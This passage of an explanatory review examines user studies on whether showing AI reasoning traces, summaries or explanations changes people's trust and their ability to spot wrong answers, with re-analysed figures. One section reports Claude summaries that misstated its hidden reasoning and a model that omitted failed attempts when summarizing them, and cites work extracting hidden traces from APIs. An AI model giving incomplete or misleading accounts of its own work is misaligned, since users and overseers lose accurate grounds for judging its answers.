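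On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the answers as more thoughtful after a wait of 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 seconds (6.11) than after 2 seconds (5.76). Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. But the wait had no significant effect on how much people trusted the information, so it probably doesn't explain by itself the higher trust ratings that Cox and colleagues found with expertise thinking.

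Chen, Gao and Liang showed participants who got no reasoning a spinner labelled "AI is thinking" for as long as the brief reasoning took to appear, so that both groups waited equally long. In the second phase, the spinner group still agreed with the AI 4 points less often than the group with brief reasoning, so a sign that the AI is busy doesn't have the same effect as text. People who saw the extensive reasoning waited longer and saw more work, but were not clearly more likely to agree. This fits what Buell and Norton found with their websites.

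Chen, Zhu and Zheng provide evidence on a much larger scale, although it concerns answers and not traces. They studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. If a model had already answered the same question, the site randomly either generated a new answer, which appeared on screen as the model wrote it, or showed a stored one almost at once. Across the 265 texts they found that visitors had seen both ways, and leaving out ties, the same text won 57% of its votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters also called it superficial and incorrect more often when it appeared at once.

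In 324,029 conversations on the site, however, answers that arrived late because a provider was busy did not win more votes. The estimates rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points from doubling the wait. Visitors were also less likely to ask another question after a slow first exchange.

The votes show that people can judge the same words differently depending on whether the text appears gradually or all at once, but the reason is unclear. Readers may take gradual text as a sign of effort, or they may find it easier to read at that pace. Chen, Zhu and Zheng acknowledge that their data can't distinguish between these explanations. The same uncertainty applies to the hiring experiment, in which the reasoning appeared word by word.

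Another, simpler explanation for the hiring result is that some participants found the AI's reasons good and changed their minds, which was usually the right thing to do in the first phase. Chen, Gao and Liang had no group that saw equally long text with bad or irrelevant arguments, so their study can't show whether people responded to the arguments or to the appearance of reasoning. The experiment by Cox and colleagues comes closer to testing this. Its thinking text contained no arguments, yet the expertise version still raised ratings of understanding and trust. The appearance of reasoning can therefore be enough to raise trust in some settings, though it probably doesn't explain every case in which a participant agreed with the AI about a job candidate.

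### What ease of reading can explain

Lim and colleagues had people rate how much they would rely on each of the study's six formats and how easy each was to understand. All six formats gave the correct answer.

| Format | Would rely on it (1 to 5) | Easy to understand (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 3.32 | 3.66 |
| Simple step-by-step explanation | 4.04 | 4.12 |
| Most common result of several attempts | 3.37 | 3.61 |
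| Plan, then steps | 3.88 | 3.62 |
| Series of smaller problems | 3.52 | 3.28 |
| General template, then its application | 3.54 | 3.08 |

People found the simple explanation easiest to understand and were most willing to rely on it. They were least willing to rely on the answer alone, though it was the second easiest to understand, and slightly more willing to rely on the template, which was the hardest. Steps therefore seem to increase willingness to rely on an answer for some reason besides ease of reading, perhaps because they give a sense that the answer has support. With 50 people and one problem each, the smaller differences in the table may be chance, and the formats differ in wording and structure as well as length. Still, adding structure to the simple steps did not make people more willing to rely on them.

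In *ReTrace* (2025), a small study of interactive diagrams of traces, most participants who explained their confidence attributed it to understanding the reasoning. One said that confidence "comes from understanding how it got this result". A few became more doubtful after seeing the model check itself repeatedly. The tidy texts in the hiring experiment were very unlikely to cause that reaction.

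Full traces would test these explanations better than any text of 60 or 180 words. They show far more work, so they should raise trust the most if people judge effort by the amount of work shown. But they are also hard to follow. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people who read traces from DeepSeek-R1 gave a typical rating of 3.46 for how well they understood the reasoning, compared with 4.55 from people who read summaries of such traces. If ease of reading matters more than visible effort, people should trust an answer more after reading a summary than after reading the full trace.

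## Does a trace help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

A trace may help somewhat. In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw full traces recognized more of the AI's correct answers than people who saw only the answers, and accepted about the same share of its wrong ones. These results don't support Palod and colleagues' claim that traces make people accept answers whether they are right or wrong. The experiment is also too small to settle their other claim, that only a display with arguments for and against the answer helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

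### Five ways to present an exam answer

Each participant judged eight answers to problems in physics, chemistry and mathematics, half of them wrong. One group saw only the answer, a second also saw DeepSeek-R1's full trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace. The fourth group saw a one-sided, model-written argument that the answer was correct, even when it was wrong. The fifth saw a model-written list of reasons why the answer might be correct and why it might not.

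One of the problems asks for an integral whose value is π²/4 − 2, and R1 got it right. The case for the answer outlines the calculation, and the case against it lists mistakes someone could make, such as taking a smaller integral inside the problem to be −1 instead of 1, which would change the result to π²/4 + 2. R1 made none of these mistakes, but a reader who can't do the calculation can't know that.

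| Display | Correct answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | d′ | Rough 95% interval for d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.20 to 0.51 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | 0.21 to 0.94 |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | 0.03 to 0.74 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 0.08 to 0.80 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 0.18 to 0.90 |

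Palod and colleagues published the two acceptance rates but not d′, which can be calculated from them. The intervals are somewhat too narrow because they were calculated as if every judgment were independent.

### Do traces persuade without informing?

The full trace raised acceptance of correct answers by almost 15 percentage points but left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged at 54%. If traces made people more likely to accept any answer, both rates should have risen.

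With the trace, readers leaned further towards accepting answers (the response bias c went from −0.18 to −0.39), but on these estimates they also became better at telling right from wrong. If the trace had only made them less demanding and left d′ at 0.16, accepting 75% of the correct answers would have meant accepting about 70% of the wrong ones, well above the observed 54%.

The one-sided explanation looks more like persuasion, since it raised acceptance of both correct answers (by 14 points) and wrong ones (by 4). But d′, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, was still higher with this explanation than with the answer alone.

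The full trace helped readers tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as arguments for and against did, so the figures don't support the idea that only the arguments help. The d′ was 0.57 for the trace and 0.54 for the arguments, and both groups judged about 60% of the answers correctly. All of the trace's gain came from correct answers, while the arguments raised acceptance of correct answers by 7 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 7. Someone who mainly wants to avoid acting on a wrong answer, which is the case Palod and colleagues have in mind, would therefore prefer the arguments.

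The trace did not help people detect errors. People who saw one still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Only 60% of verdicts were correct, and random guessing would have given 50%.

### How much could be chance?

Three of the groups each made 100 judgments of correct answers and 100 of wrong ones, while the answer-only group and the group shown arguments on both sides made 96 of each. d′ was 0.42 higher with the full trace than with the answer alone, with a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.9, so the trace may have helped a great deal or not at all. The trace appeared to leave acceptance of wrong answers unchanged, but the data would also fit a change of up to 14 points in either direction. The increase in acceptance of correct answers is better supported, with an interval from about 2 to 28 points, but it is one of many possible comparisons among the five groups.

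The paper's appendix contains significance tests, but they don't answer the question most people would ask. They compare each display with the arguments for and against, and so never compare the trace with the bare answer. Of the 12 tests on acceptance and accuracy, two have a p-value below 0.05:

- The odds of a correct verdict were 28% lower with the answer alone than with arguments on both sides (p = 0.032).
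- The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.7 times as high with the one-sided explanation as with arguments on both sides (p = 0.017).

Neither result would be significant after the usual Bonferroni correction for 12 tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.004. The full trace did not differ significantly from the arguments for and against in overall accuracy (p = 0.93), acceptance of wrong answers (p = 0.14) or acceptance of correct ones (p = 0.07).

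The first of the two significant results is less certain than its p-value of 0.032 suggests. In the same appendix's comparison of raw percentages, the advantage of arguments on both sides over the bare answer is 7.3 points, with an interval from −2.6 to 17. The p-value comes from a regression that accounts for each person judging several answers. That adjustment normally makes an estimate less certain, so it is odd that the regression estimate is more certain than the raw comparison.

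A larger experiment could settle the matter. If the true rates of accepting wrong answers were 54% with a trace and 47% with arguments on both sides, the experiment would need about 770 judgments of wrong answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each person judged four wrong answers, each group would need almost 200 people instead of 25.

More problems would help too. Everyone judged the same four problems, two with correct answers and two with wrong ones, plus four drawn at random from a larger pool, so half of all judgments of wrong answers concern the same two answers. If R1's error on one of them was unusually convincing, it would affect every group's results.

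### Readers who thought they knew the answer

Before participants saw the AI's answer, they said whether they knew the solution immediately, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. The table gives the share of correct verdicts and then false trust (the share of accepted answers that were wrong).

| Display | "I know it" | "Might solve it" | "Cannot solve it" |
|---|---|---|---|
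| Answer only | 80.0% / 29.2% | 47.4% / 51.0% | 46.7% / 54.3% |
| Full trace | 63.6% / 33.3% | 61.7% / 41.3% | 58.9% / 43.9% |
| Summary | 79.2% / 21.4% | 51.8% / 44.9% | 57.0% / 48.1% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% / 33.3% | 61.0% / 37.3% | 51.2% / 53.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% / 28.6% | 64.0% / 35.7% | 56.7% / 45.9% |

The first column is weak evidence that explanations confuse people who know the subject, because it contains very few judgments. The percentages imply about 11 in the full-trace group and 35 in the answer-only group. With only 11 judgments, one more correct verdict would raise the full-trace figure by 9 percentage points.

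By chance, the answer-only group had about three times as many problems that its members thought they could solve at once, and it did well on them. This made showing only the answer look better in the overall results. On the remaining problems, people who saw only the answer gave correct verdicts 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, while people who saw a full trace or arguments on both sides were correct 60% of the time. The 13-point gap is about two and a half standard errors if the judgments were independent.

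This is the experiment's best evidence that a trace can inform people who don't know the answer, but it is weak evidence because it comes from splitting a small sample after the fact. Palod and colleagues recommend showing arguments on both sides to readers who cannot solve the problem. Among those readers, though, people shown the full trace gave slightly more correct verdicts and showed slightly less false trust than people shown arguments on both sides. Both differences are far too small to mean anything.

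### When a trace seems helpful

After each verdict, participants who had seen any kind of explanation said whether it helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations, which a model wrote without reference to how R1 got its answer, but for only 56.5% of the full traces, which come closest to a record of that process.

When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and were right 55.8% of the time. When they didn't, they accepted 35.6% and were right 66.7% of the time. These percentages and the matching ones for false trust are enough to work out the counts.

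| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace, helpful | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| Full trace, not helpful | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |
| For and against, helpful | 53 of 73 (73%) | 30 of 66 (45%) |
| For and against, not helpful | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

The evidence here gives some support to the charge that traces persuade people. Those who felt they understood a trace accepted nearly every answer, right or wrong. That feeling was a poor guide to whether the answer was right, because people found the trace helpful for 62 of the 100 correct answers and 51 of the 100 wrong ones.

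Most of the successful error detection happened when people did not find the trace helpful. In those cases they rejected 38 of 49 wrong answers, but also 18 of 38 correct ones. Palod and colleagues suggest that a poor explanation lowers trust, and that this helped readers here because most of the answers with such traces were wrong. When people saw arguments on both sides instead, those who found them helpful still distinguished fairly well between right and wrong answers, while those who did not find them helpful accepted both about equally often.

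This relationship may not be causal. Whether people found a trace helpful was not experimentally assigned, and they were asked about it only after judging the answer. People who had just rejected an answer may have been reluctant to say that its reasoning had helped, which would produce some of the same pattern even if feeling that they understood had no influence on their verdict.

### What changes if the AI is usually right

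With a full trace, 41.9% of the accepted answers were wrong, but so were half of all the answers. If the AI were right 95% of the time and readers behaved in the same way, the figure would be

(0.05 × 0.54) / (0.05 × 0.54 + 0.95 × 0.75) = 3.7%.

The AI's accuracy also affects which display comes out ahead:

| Share of the AI's answers that are correct | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| False trust, answer only | 47.3% | 18.3% | 4.5% |
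| False trust, full trace | 41.9% | 15.3% | 3.7% |
| False trust, for and against | 40.9% | 14.8% | 3.5% |
| Correct verdicts, answer only | 53.1% | 57.5% | 59.7% |
| Correct verdicts, full trace | 60.5% | 69.2% | 73.6% |
| Correct verdicts, for and against | 60.4% | 64.8% | 67.0% |

Showing people the full trace and showing them arguments for and against the answer led to equally many correct verdicts, but only because the AI was right half the time. The trace helped more with recognizing right answers, and the arguments helped more with catching wrong ones. The trace would therefore lead to more correct verdicts if the AI were usually right, and the arguments would if it were usually wrong.

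But if an AI is right 95% of the time, a reader who accepted every answer would judge 95% of them correctly, more than any group in the table. People read carefully to catch the other 5%. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 would be wrong, and people would accept 27 of those with or without a full trace. With the trace, they would reject about 240 correct answers instead of 380. That helps if rejecting an answer means redoing the work, but it doesn't help someone who shows traces to users as a safeguard against errors.

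All of this assumes that readers stay as watchful when errors are rare.

### Other experiments with arguments on both sides

Giving readers both sides is an older idea than reasoning models. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested it on fact-checking, with 16 people per group and 20 claims each. People with no help judged 59% of the claims correctly. Those who read an explanation from ChatGPT judged 74% correctly, about the same as those who read ten Wikipedia passages (73%), and took less than half as long as the Wikipedia readers. But ChatGPT misjudged 22% of the claims, and on those, people who read its explanations were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people with no help.

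Si and colleagues then had ChatGPT argue both that a claim was true and that it was false. This significantly reduced over-reliance on wrong explanations, but people still did no better than with the Wikipedia passages. One true claim was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. ChatGPT argued against it by citing Neptune's 14 known moons as a contradiction. An argument this bad may help an attentive reader by suggesting that there is no better case against the claim, but a bad argument about an integral is much harder to recognize.

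The studies also differ in whether readers saw the AI's answer, which may matter. Palod and colleagues always showed it, while the readers who got both sides from ChatGPT did not see its verdict and so had no recommendation to follow. Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes that a system need not recommend anything, and should instead give people evidence for and against whichever possibility they want to examine. A controlled test of this proposal, *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), found better decisions and less over-reliance than with ordinary recommendations, but people were slightly more likely to reject good advice.

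In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) asked people to identify deceptive reviews and showed them a prediction that conflicted with the model's, along with an explanation for it. People relied less on the model's predictions, and their overall accuracy did not fall. This agrees with the other results on over-reliance, but readers mostly just became more cautious.

In the newest study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about little-known scientific developments, with three short turns each. Human judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading the debate and 57.6% afterwards (p = 0.028). When a single AI argued for one statement, which could be the false one, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before,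 48.8% after).

The comparison favours hearing both sides, but the gain is less impressive than it sounds. Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic, and judges in the debate group began well below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. If the debate had only made them doubt their beliefs and guess, their accuracy would still have risen by almost 9 points. Their final accuracy of 57.6% seems to come from about 92 judgments, which is too few to show clearly that they did better than guessing.

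### When readers can check the reasoning

Palod and colleagues chose readers who would struggle to verify the answers. People may get more out of an explanation if they can compare it with the question, and *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence for this. Participants were given ten LSAT logic problems and the help of an AI that was right on six. One group of 20 saw only the AI's answers, and another group of 20 also saw explanations by ChatGPT-5.

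With the explanation, people chose the AI's answer on 89.2% of the problems it got right, up from 62.5%. On the problems it got wrong, they found the correct answer 47.5% of the time, up from 27.5%. Overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, above the AI's own 60%. Explanations written by human experts helped much less, with overall accuracy reaching 55.5%.

This is a far better result than anything in the exam experiment. Persuasion alone can't explain it, because merely persuasive explanations would have made people do worse on the problems the AI got wrong. The result is still tentative, because the groups were small and the paper prints identical test statistics for accuracy and for recovery from errors, at least one of which is probably a mistake. The explanations also weren't traces, and the summaries that Fernandes and colleagues tested on similar problems brought no such gain.

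Cohen and colleagues did not find this benefit on visual puzzles, in which people have to infer the missing panel of a pattern. Explanations did not make people significantly more accurate than seeing the AI's answer alone. When the AI was wrong, people who read explanations found the correct solution on only 16.2% of the puzzles, the lowest figure for any of the four displays, though the differences between displays were not quite significant (p = 0.055).

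In another experiment with these puzzles, 27 people answered first on their own, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation in words or as a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the answer, then slipped to 48.8% with the explanation. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed with the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 with the explanation. These explanations came much closer than full traces did to persuading people without informing them.

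A plausible reason for the difference is that an LSAT problem contains everything a reader needs to test an argument, in the same words the argument uses. If an explanation claims that a rule excludes an option, the reader can look at the rule. To check an explanation of a visual puzzle, people have to match descriptions to shapes, and to check R1's work on an entrance exam, they need to know the physics or calculus. But the LSAT and puzzle experiments also used different models to give the answers, and people found the tasks differently difficult, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. A direct test would show the same traces to people who can check them and people who can't, with enough participants to compare the two groups' d′.

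## Is a full trace or a summary better for the reader?

A summary is probably better for most people. It is easier to understand than a full trace, and people trust the AI about equally after reading either. In the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, people who saw summaries also solved more problems than people who saw full traces, although the two groups worked with different AI models.

The best argument for the full trace is that a summary can leave out doubts and failed attempts that might have warned the reader of a wrong answer. Researchers have found summaries that do this. But there is little evidence so far that people notice such warnings when they have the full trace.

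### Ten logic problems and an unreliable AI

In the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, participants answered ten law school admission problems with the help of an AI. In one problem, they had to choose the closest parallel to Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common, and one option was that jumbo shrimp may not actually be very big. Participants had to send the AI at least one message about each problem and could ask as many further questions as they liked. The AI was right on five of the ten.

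One group saw only the AI's answer, another saw the full trace before the answer, and a third saw a summary of the trace together with the answer.

| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Overestimation | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
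| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.289 | 0.342 | 0.296 |

The full-trace group solved about 0.7 fewer problems than either the summary group or the group that saw only the answer (p < 0.001 for both comparisons), although the researchers had predicted that both kinds of trace would help people solve more. The summary and answer-only groups differed by 0.07 problems (95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.2), so a summary of this kind probably makes little difference to how many such problems people solve.

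Full traces and summaries each raised trust by about 0.2 points, with no clear difference between them. This result doesn't support either visible effort or ease of reading as the main reason for trust, though the two effects may have cancelled each other out.

People in all three groups thought they had solved about eight problems. Their Brier scores were all worse than the 0.25 they would have got by reporting 50% confidence every time. On average, they were only 5 to 7 percentage points more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, and neither kind of trace changed this gap significantly. People who said they monitored their own thinking while working with AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others did.

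People who read a full trace or a summary were also overconfident in the AI's answers. They rated their confidence at about 77 out of 100 on average, although half of the answers were wrong.

### Why did people with full traces do worse?

The difference in models may partly explain this. The full traces came from gpt-oss-20b, while the other two groups used GPT-5. Both models scored equally on these problems, but gpt-oss-20b may write less clearly or give worse replies to follow-up questions.

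The full-trace group also had to press a button to see the AI's answer. The researchers wanted people to form their own view first. They argue that this should have helped, so the full trace may be even more harmful than it appears. That is possible, but participants could also move on without pressing the button, and those who did had to work out the AI's answer from a long text.

Someone who copied every answer from the AI would have solved five problems, so an average of 5.46 could mean that people with full traces followed the AI more often, or that they rejected correct answers they would otherwise have accepted. The paper doesn't give separate scores for the problems the AI got right and the ones it got wrong, so readers can't calculate how often people accepted correct and incorrect answers.

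Participants' written comments offer slight support for the idea that people shown the full trace followed the AI more. About 35% of the full-trace group said they accepted the AI's answers with little checking, compared with 27.5% of the summary group. One person "just followed exactly what it suggested". About 21% of the full-trace group said they worked out their own answer and compared it with the AI's, against 29% of the summary group. Both differences could be due to chance, with p-values of roughly 0.1. Another 10% of the full-trace group found the trace a burden. One of them called the responses "so incredibly long", and another asked the AI to "dumb it down" and make it shorter.

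The comparison between the summary and the answer alone is better controlled, because both groups used GPT-5. But people who saw summaries also had to rate the AI's reasoning after every problem, which may have affected how much they trusted the AI. They took longer too, averaging 59 minutes compared with 43, partly because of these extra questions. Still, the finding that summaries raise trust without improving performance is fairly solid. Full traces may make people do worse only with gpt-oss-20b or when the answer is behind a button.

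### Did enjoyment make people overconfident?

Fernandes and colleagues also considered two reasons why people who saw traces might overestimate their scores more. These people might have trusted the AI more or enjoyed using it more. The researchers measured enjoyment as hedonic quality, which is how interesting, exciting and novel a system seems. On a scale from −3 to +3, hedonic quality was 0.73 with the answer alone, 1.32 with the full trace and 1.31 with the summary.

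To compare the two reasons, they used mediation analysis, which estimates two links and multiplies them:

indirect effect = (effect of the display on enjoyment) × (link between enjoyment and overestimation).

The full trace raised enjoyment by 0.45 standard deviations. Among people with the same display and the same level of trust, one standard deviation more enjoyment went with 0.15 standard deviations more overestimation. Multiplying the two gives the trace's estimated effect on overestimation through enjoyment, 0.067 standard deviations (95% interval 0.018 to 0.129). The same calculation for trust gives about 0.02 (0.26 × 0.09), which was not significant. The researchers conclude that enjoyment, not trust, explains part of the overestimation. They suggest that people take a smooth, pleasant exchange as a sign that they have done well.

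But the indirect effect of 0.067 standard deviations is small, about 0.14 problems, or a fifth of the 0.7 by which the full trace increased overestimation. Trust and enjoyment were also closely correlated (r = 0.65), so their effects are hard to separate, and trust had a significant indirect effect when the researchers left enjoyment out. People also rated their enjoyment after the task, so some may have enjoyed it more because they thought they had done well.

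The result with full traces also has a simpler explanation. Overestimation is the number of problems people think they solved minus the number they did solve. People who saw full traces gave almost the same estimates as people who saw only the answer (7.91 and 7.92), so they overestimated more because they solved fewer problems. Estimates hardly depended on scores in any group (r was about 0.1), so anything that lowers people's scores will also increase their overestimation, whether or not they enjoy the task.

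Summaries increased overestimation by only 0.22 problems, which may well be due to chance (p = 0.55).

### Which is easier to understand?

*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* compared four kinds of reasoning on simple questions about the timing of events in a person's life. Each participant saw five questions with the AI's answers and one kind of reasoning. One group read DeepSeek-R1's full traces, and another read summaries of under 100 words. A third read explanations that a model wrote after being told the answer was correct. The fourth read verified traces, which a program assembled from the relevant facts. Each group had 25 people, although the paper gives the total as 100 in some places and 125 in others.

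| Rating (1 to 5) | Full trace | Summary | After-the-fact explanation | Verified trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| It had no major gaps or missing steps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| It was consistent with the facts | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

People found full traces the hardest to understand and by far the most frustrating to read, and both differences from the summaries were significant. The paper calls the ratings it reports medians, but a median of whole-number ratings can't be 4.65, so they are probably means. It also reports that full traces and summaries did not quite differ significantly in mental demand (p = 0.055), which is hard to reconcile with a gap of almost 1.8 points.

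People also thought the summaries had fewer gaps than the full traces, even though a summary of under 100 words must leave out much of a long trace. Someone who has only the summary can't see what is missing, and may assume the summary is complete because it reads smoothly.

Fernandes and colleagues found no such difference in workload. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated it at 45.2 with full traces, 45.6 with summaries and 43.9 with the answer alone. They reported less frustration with either kind of trace (about 29) than with the answer alone (38). The tasks may explain why the two studies' results differ. People who have to rate a trace must read it, even if the question is easy. The law school problems, by contrast, were hard, and people could skim a trace they found too long.

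People who have to find an error can't skim a trace as easily as other readers can. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants who checked traces for mistakes complained that the traces were long and had no summary. Some also lost track of how the premises led to the conclusion when the model corrected itself.

*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* also compared the texts as training material for other models. Four small models were trained on each kind and tested on 950 questions. Three of the four were most accurate after training on R1's full traces. The verified traces, which people rated highly, were among the worst training material, along with deliberately incorrect ones. A text that is useful for training a model may therefore be a poor one to show people, and developers can use different texts for the two purposes.

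The paper recommends giving users separate explanations instead of traces. But the researchers made the summaries and explanations only from traces that led to correct answers, so the ratings can't show which kind of text would help readers notice a wrong answer. An explanation can also seem helpful without making errors easier to spot, as the one-sided explanations did in the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues.

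### What summaries leave out

In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), researchers obtained reasoning that Anthropic does not show to users and compared it with Claude's summaries. The hidden text was about five times as long as the summaries. The researchers used AI to find suspicious summaries and then inspected them by hand.

In one case, Claude tentatively recalled a value in its reasoning, but the summary presented the value as definite. In others, the model was checking an answer, but the summary made the check look like an independent derivation. One summary covered only the end of the reasoning, which was about how to format the answer, and contained no mathematics. The researchers were looking for bad summaries, so these cases don't show how often such errors occur.

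Such changes can affect what a reader does next. If "I think the bridge opened in 1932, or maybe 1937" becomes "the bridge opened in 1932", the reader loses a reason to look up the date. A reader who mistakes a check for a new derivation may think that two separate calculations support the answer.

Summaries can also leave out failed attempts. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025) describes how Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the 24 game, in which a player combines numbers with arithmetic to make 24. The model tried many combinations, but when the researchers asked it to summarize all of them, it listed only a few, so anyone relying on the summary would have underestimated how much it had tried. The researchers suggest that the model omitted attempts because developers train models to produce a final result, not to report everything that came before it.

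Summaries sometimes leave out failed attempts because the instructions ask for this. *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks* (2026) uses condensed traces to help models solve new problems. One of its prompts asks for at most seven steps and tells the model to "remove failed or irrelevant attempts". Another asks for the mistakes instead, including why they are tempting and how to detect them. The researchers didn't write these prompts for texts that users would read, but a summarizer that can describe mistakes for another model can presumably describe them for a person.

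There is also evidence that models can shorten traces accurately. *R3* (2025), a project to train models that grade other models' answers, used a model to cut "redundant or unnecessary thinking loops" from R1's traces while keeping their tone and order. Human annotators rated 84 of the shortened traces an average of 2.8 out of 3 for faithfulness to the originals. But this rating may not show whether the cuts matter to someone judging the answer. If a model rechecks the same step four times and changes nothing, a summarizer may well cut the repetition, while a reader might take it as a sign that the model was unsure.

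Companies could run similar tests on the summaries in their products. OpenAI reports a score of 0.95 out of 1 for its o3 and o4-mini summarizer, but this score, like its earlier test for o1, measures only whether summaries avoid content that breaks OpenAI's rules.

Some readers get no summary at all. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) used OpenAI's models to assess cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The summary was empty in 50%, 20% or 7% of cases, depending on the prompt and settings, although the models had used thousands of tokens on reasoning.

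### Does the missing material matter?

A summary that gives only the main steps of a solution leaves out the model's doubts and checks. This does the most harm if they are related to whether the answer is correct, and *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) found some evidence that they are. In 500 traces from five open models, the way exploration and checking unfolded helped predict whether the answer was right. For example, traces with correct answers more often contained explicit checks near the beginning and the end.

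*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) argues that traces are more useful for spotting unreliable answers than for confirming good ones. If so, a summary that gives the argument for an answer but omits the doubts loses the more useful part of the trace.

The checks mentioned in a summary may not be good evidence of reliable references either. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) analysed more than 1,700 summaries. At higher reasoning effort, more summaries showed strong signs of concern about whether references were accurate and authentic. But summaries with stronger signs of checking did not consistently come with better references. A reader who sees that the model "verified the sources" should still look them up.

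How much a full trace adds may also depend on who reads it. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Algaba and colleagues that tested how well readers could predict whether answers were correct. The benefit of a summary or a trace varied substantially with the reader's strength and with how much of the original question the reader could see. The readers in this kind of research are usually AI models, but people may differ in a similar way. For example, a mathematician might learn a lot from a failed attempt that a beginner would not understand.

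The best evidence on human readers is still the experiment by Palod and colleagues, because their summaries came from the same R1 traces that the full-trace group saw. People accepted wrong answers slightly more often with the full trace than with the summary, by 3 percentage points, so there is no sign that the material left out of the summaries helps people reject wrong answers. But the groups were small, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −11 to 17 points, so the full trace could be noticeably better or worse than the summary at protecting people from errors.

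Fernandes and colleagues propose a follow-up that uses one model for every group and compares its full traces with summaries of those traces. Adding a group whose summaries deliberately keep the doubts and the main calculations would be useful. For the coat problem, such a summary might read: "First assumed that the two changes cancel out, then noticed that the second 25% applies to the reduced price of 60 euros. 60 + 15 = 75." The summary is much shorter than the trace, but it still shows the reader where the likely mistake is and gives them a sum to check.

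## Do self-corrections and hesitation words make a trace look more careful?

Self-corrections and hesitation words make a trace look more careful to some readers, but others take them as a sign of doubt or confusion, and nobody knows which reaction is more common. No experiment with human readers seems to have added or removed self-corrections, or words such as "wait", while keeping the answer the same. The closest evidence is from *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which ended explanations with a sentence that sounded either confident or unsure. People trusted the AI more after the confident one.

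### Where the words come from

DeepSeek-R1 writes hesitation words at fairly predictable points. Marjanović and colleagues divided 400 of its traces into stages, using GPT-4o to label them and inspecting the results themselves. R1 usually restates the problem, works towards a first answer, and goes back over it before settling on a final one. A phrase like "Hm, let me verify that" often accompanies the first answer, and "wait" or "alternatively" often starts another pass over it. Near the end, R1 writes something like "I think I'm confident now".

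One of these traces is about a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white fiber. Near the start R1 writes, "I'm not super confident with these kinds of problems". It soon reaches the right answer, 3 bolts, then rechecks it three times and gets 3 each time. All three rechecks go over what "half that much" refers to, though they may make the trace look thorough.

Marjanović and colleagues call this repetition rumination, and found more of it on harder mathematics problems. People monitor their confidence while they solve a problem and use it to decide whether to change course. The researchers doubt that R1's rechecks reflect similar monitoring, because R1 keeps re-examining points it has just confirmed.

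Training could have produced this style in at least two ways. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero only for its answers and format, yet "wait" became more common in its traces. This suggests that reviewing its work helped the model, although the reviewing may just have come with longer traces. For the public version, DeepSeek also had an intermediate model generate about 600,000 reasoning examples, filtered them and trained a fresh copy of the base model on them. DeepSeek has disclosed little about this data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the human-sounding style comes from the selection of examples.

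*The First Impression Problem* (2025) argues that a reasoning model has an internal bias towards some answer, a kind of first guess. The further off this guess was, the longer the traces were and the more reflection words, such as "wait", they contained. The paper attributes this to the guess and not to the difficulty of the question. If that is right, many reflection words in a trace may be a sign that the model's working conflicts with its first guess. A few are weaker evidence of this, since models also wrote some when the guess was close, perhaps to check the result.

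### Care, uncertainty or confusion

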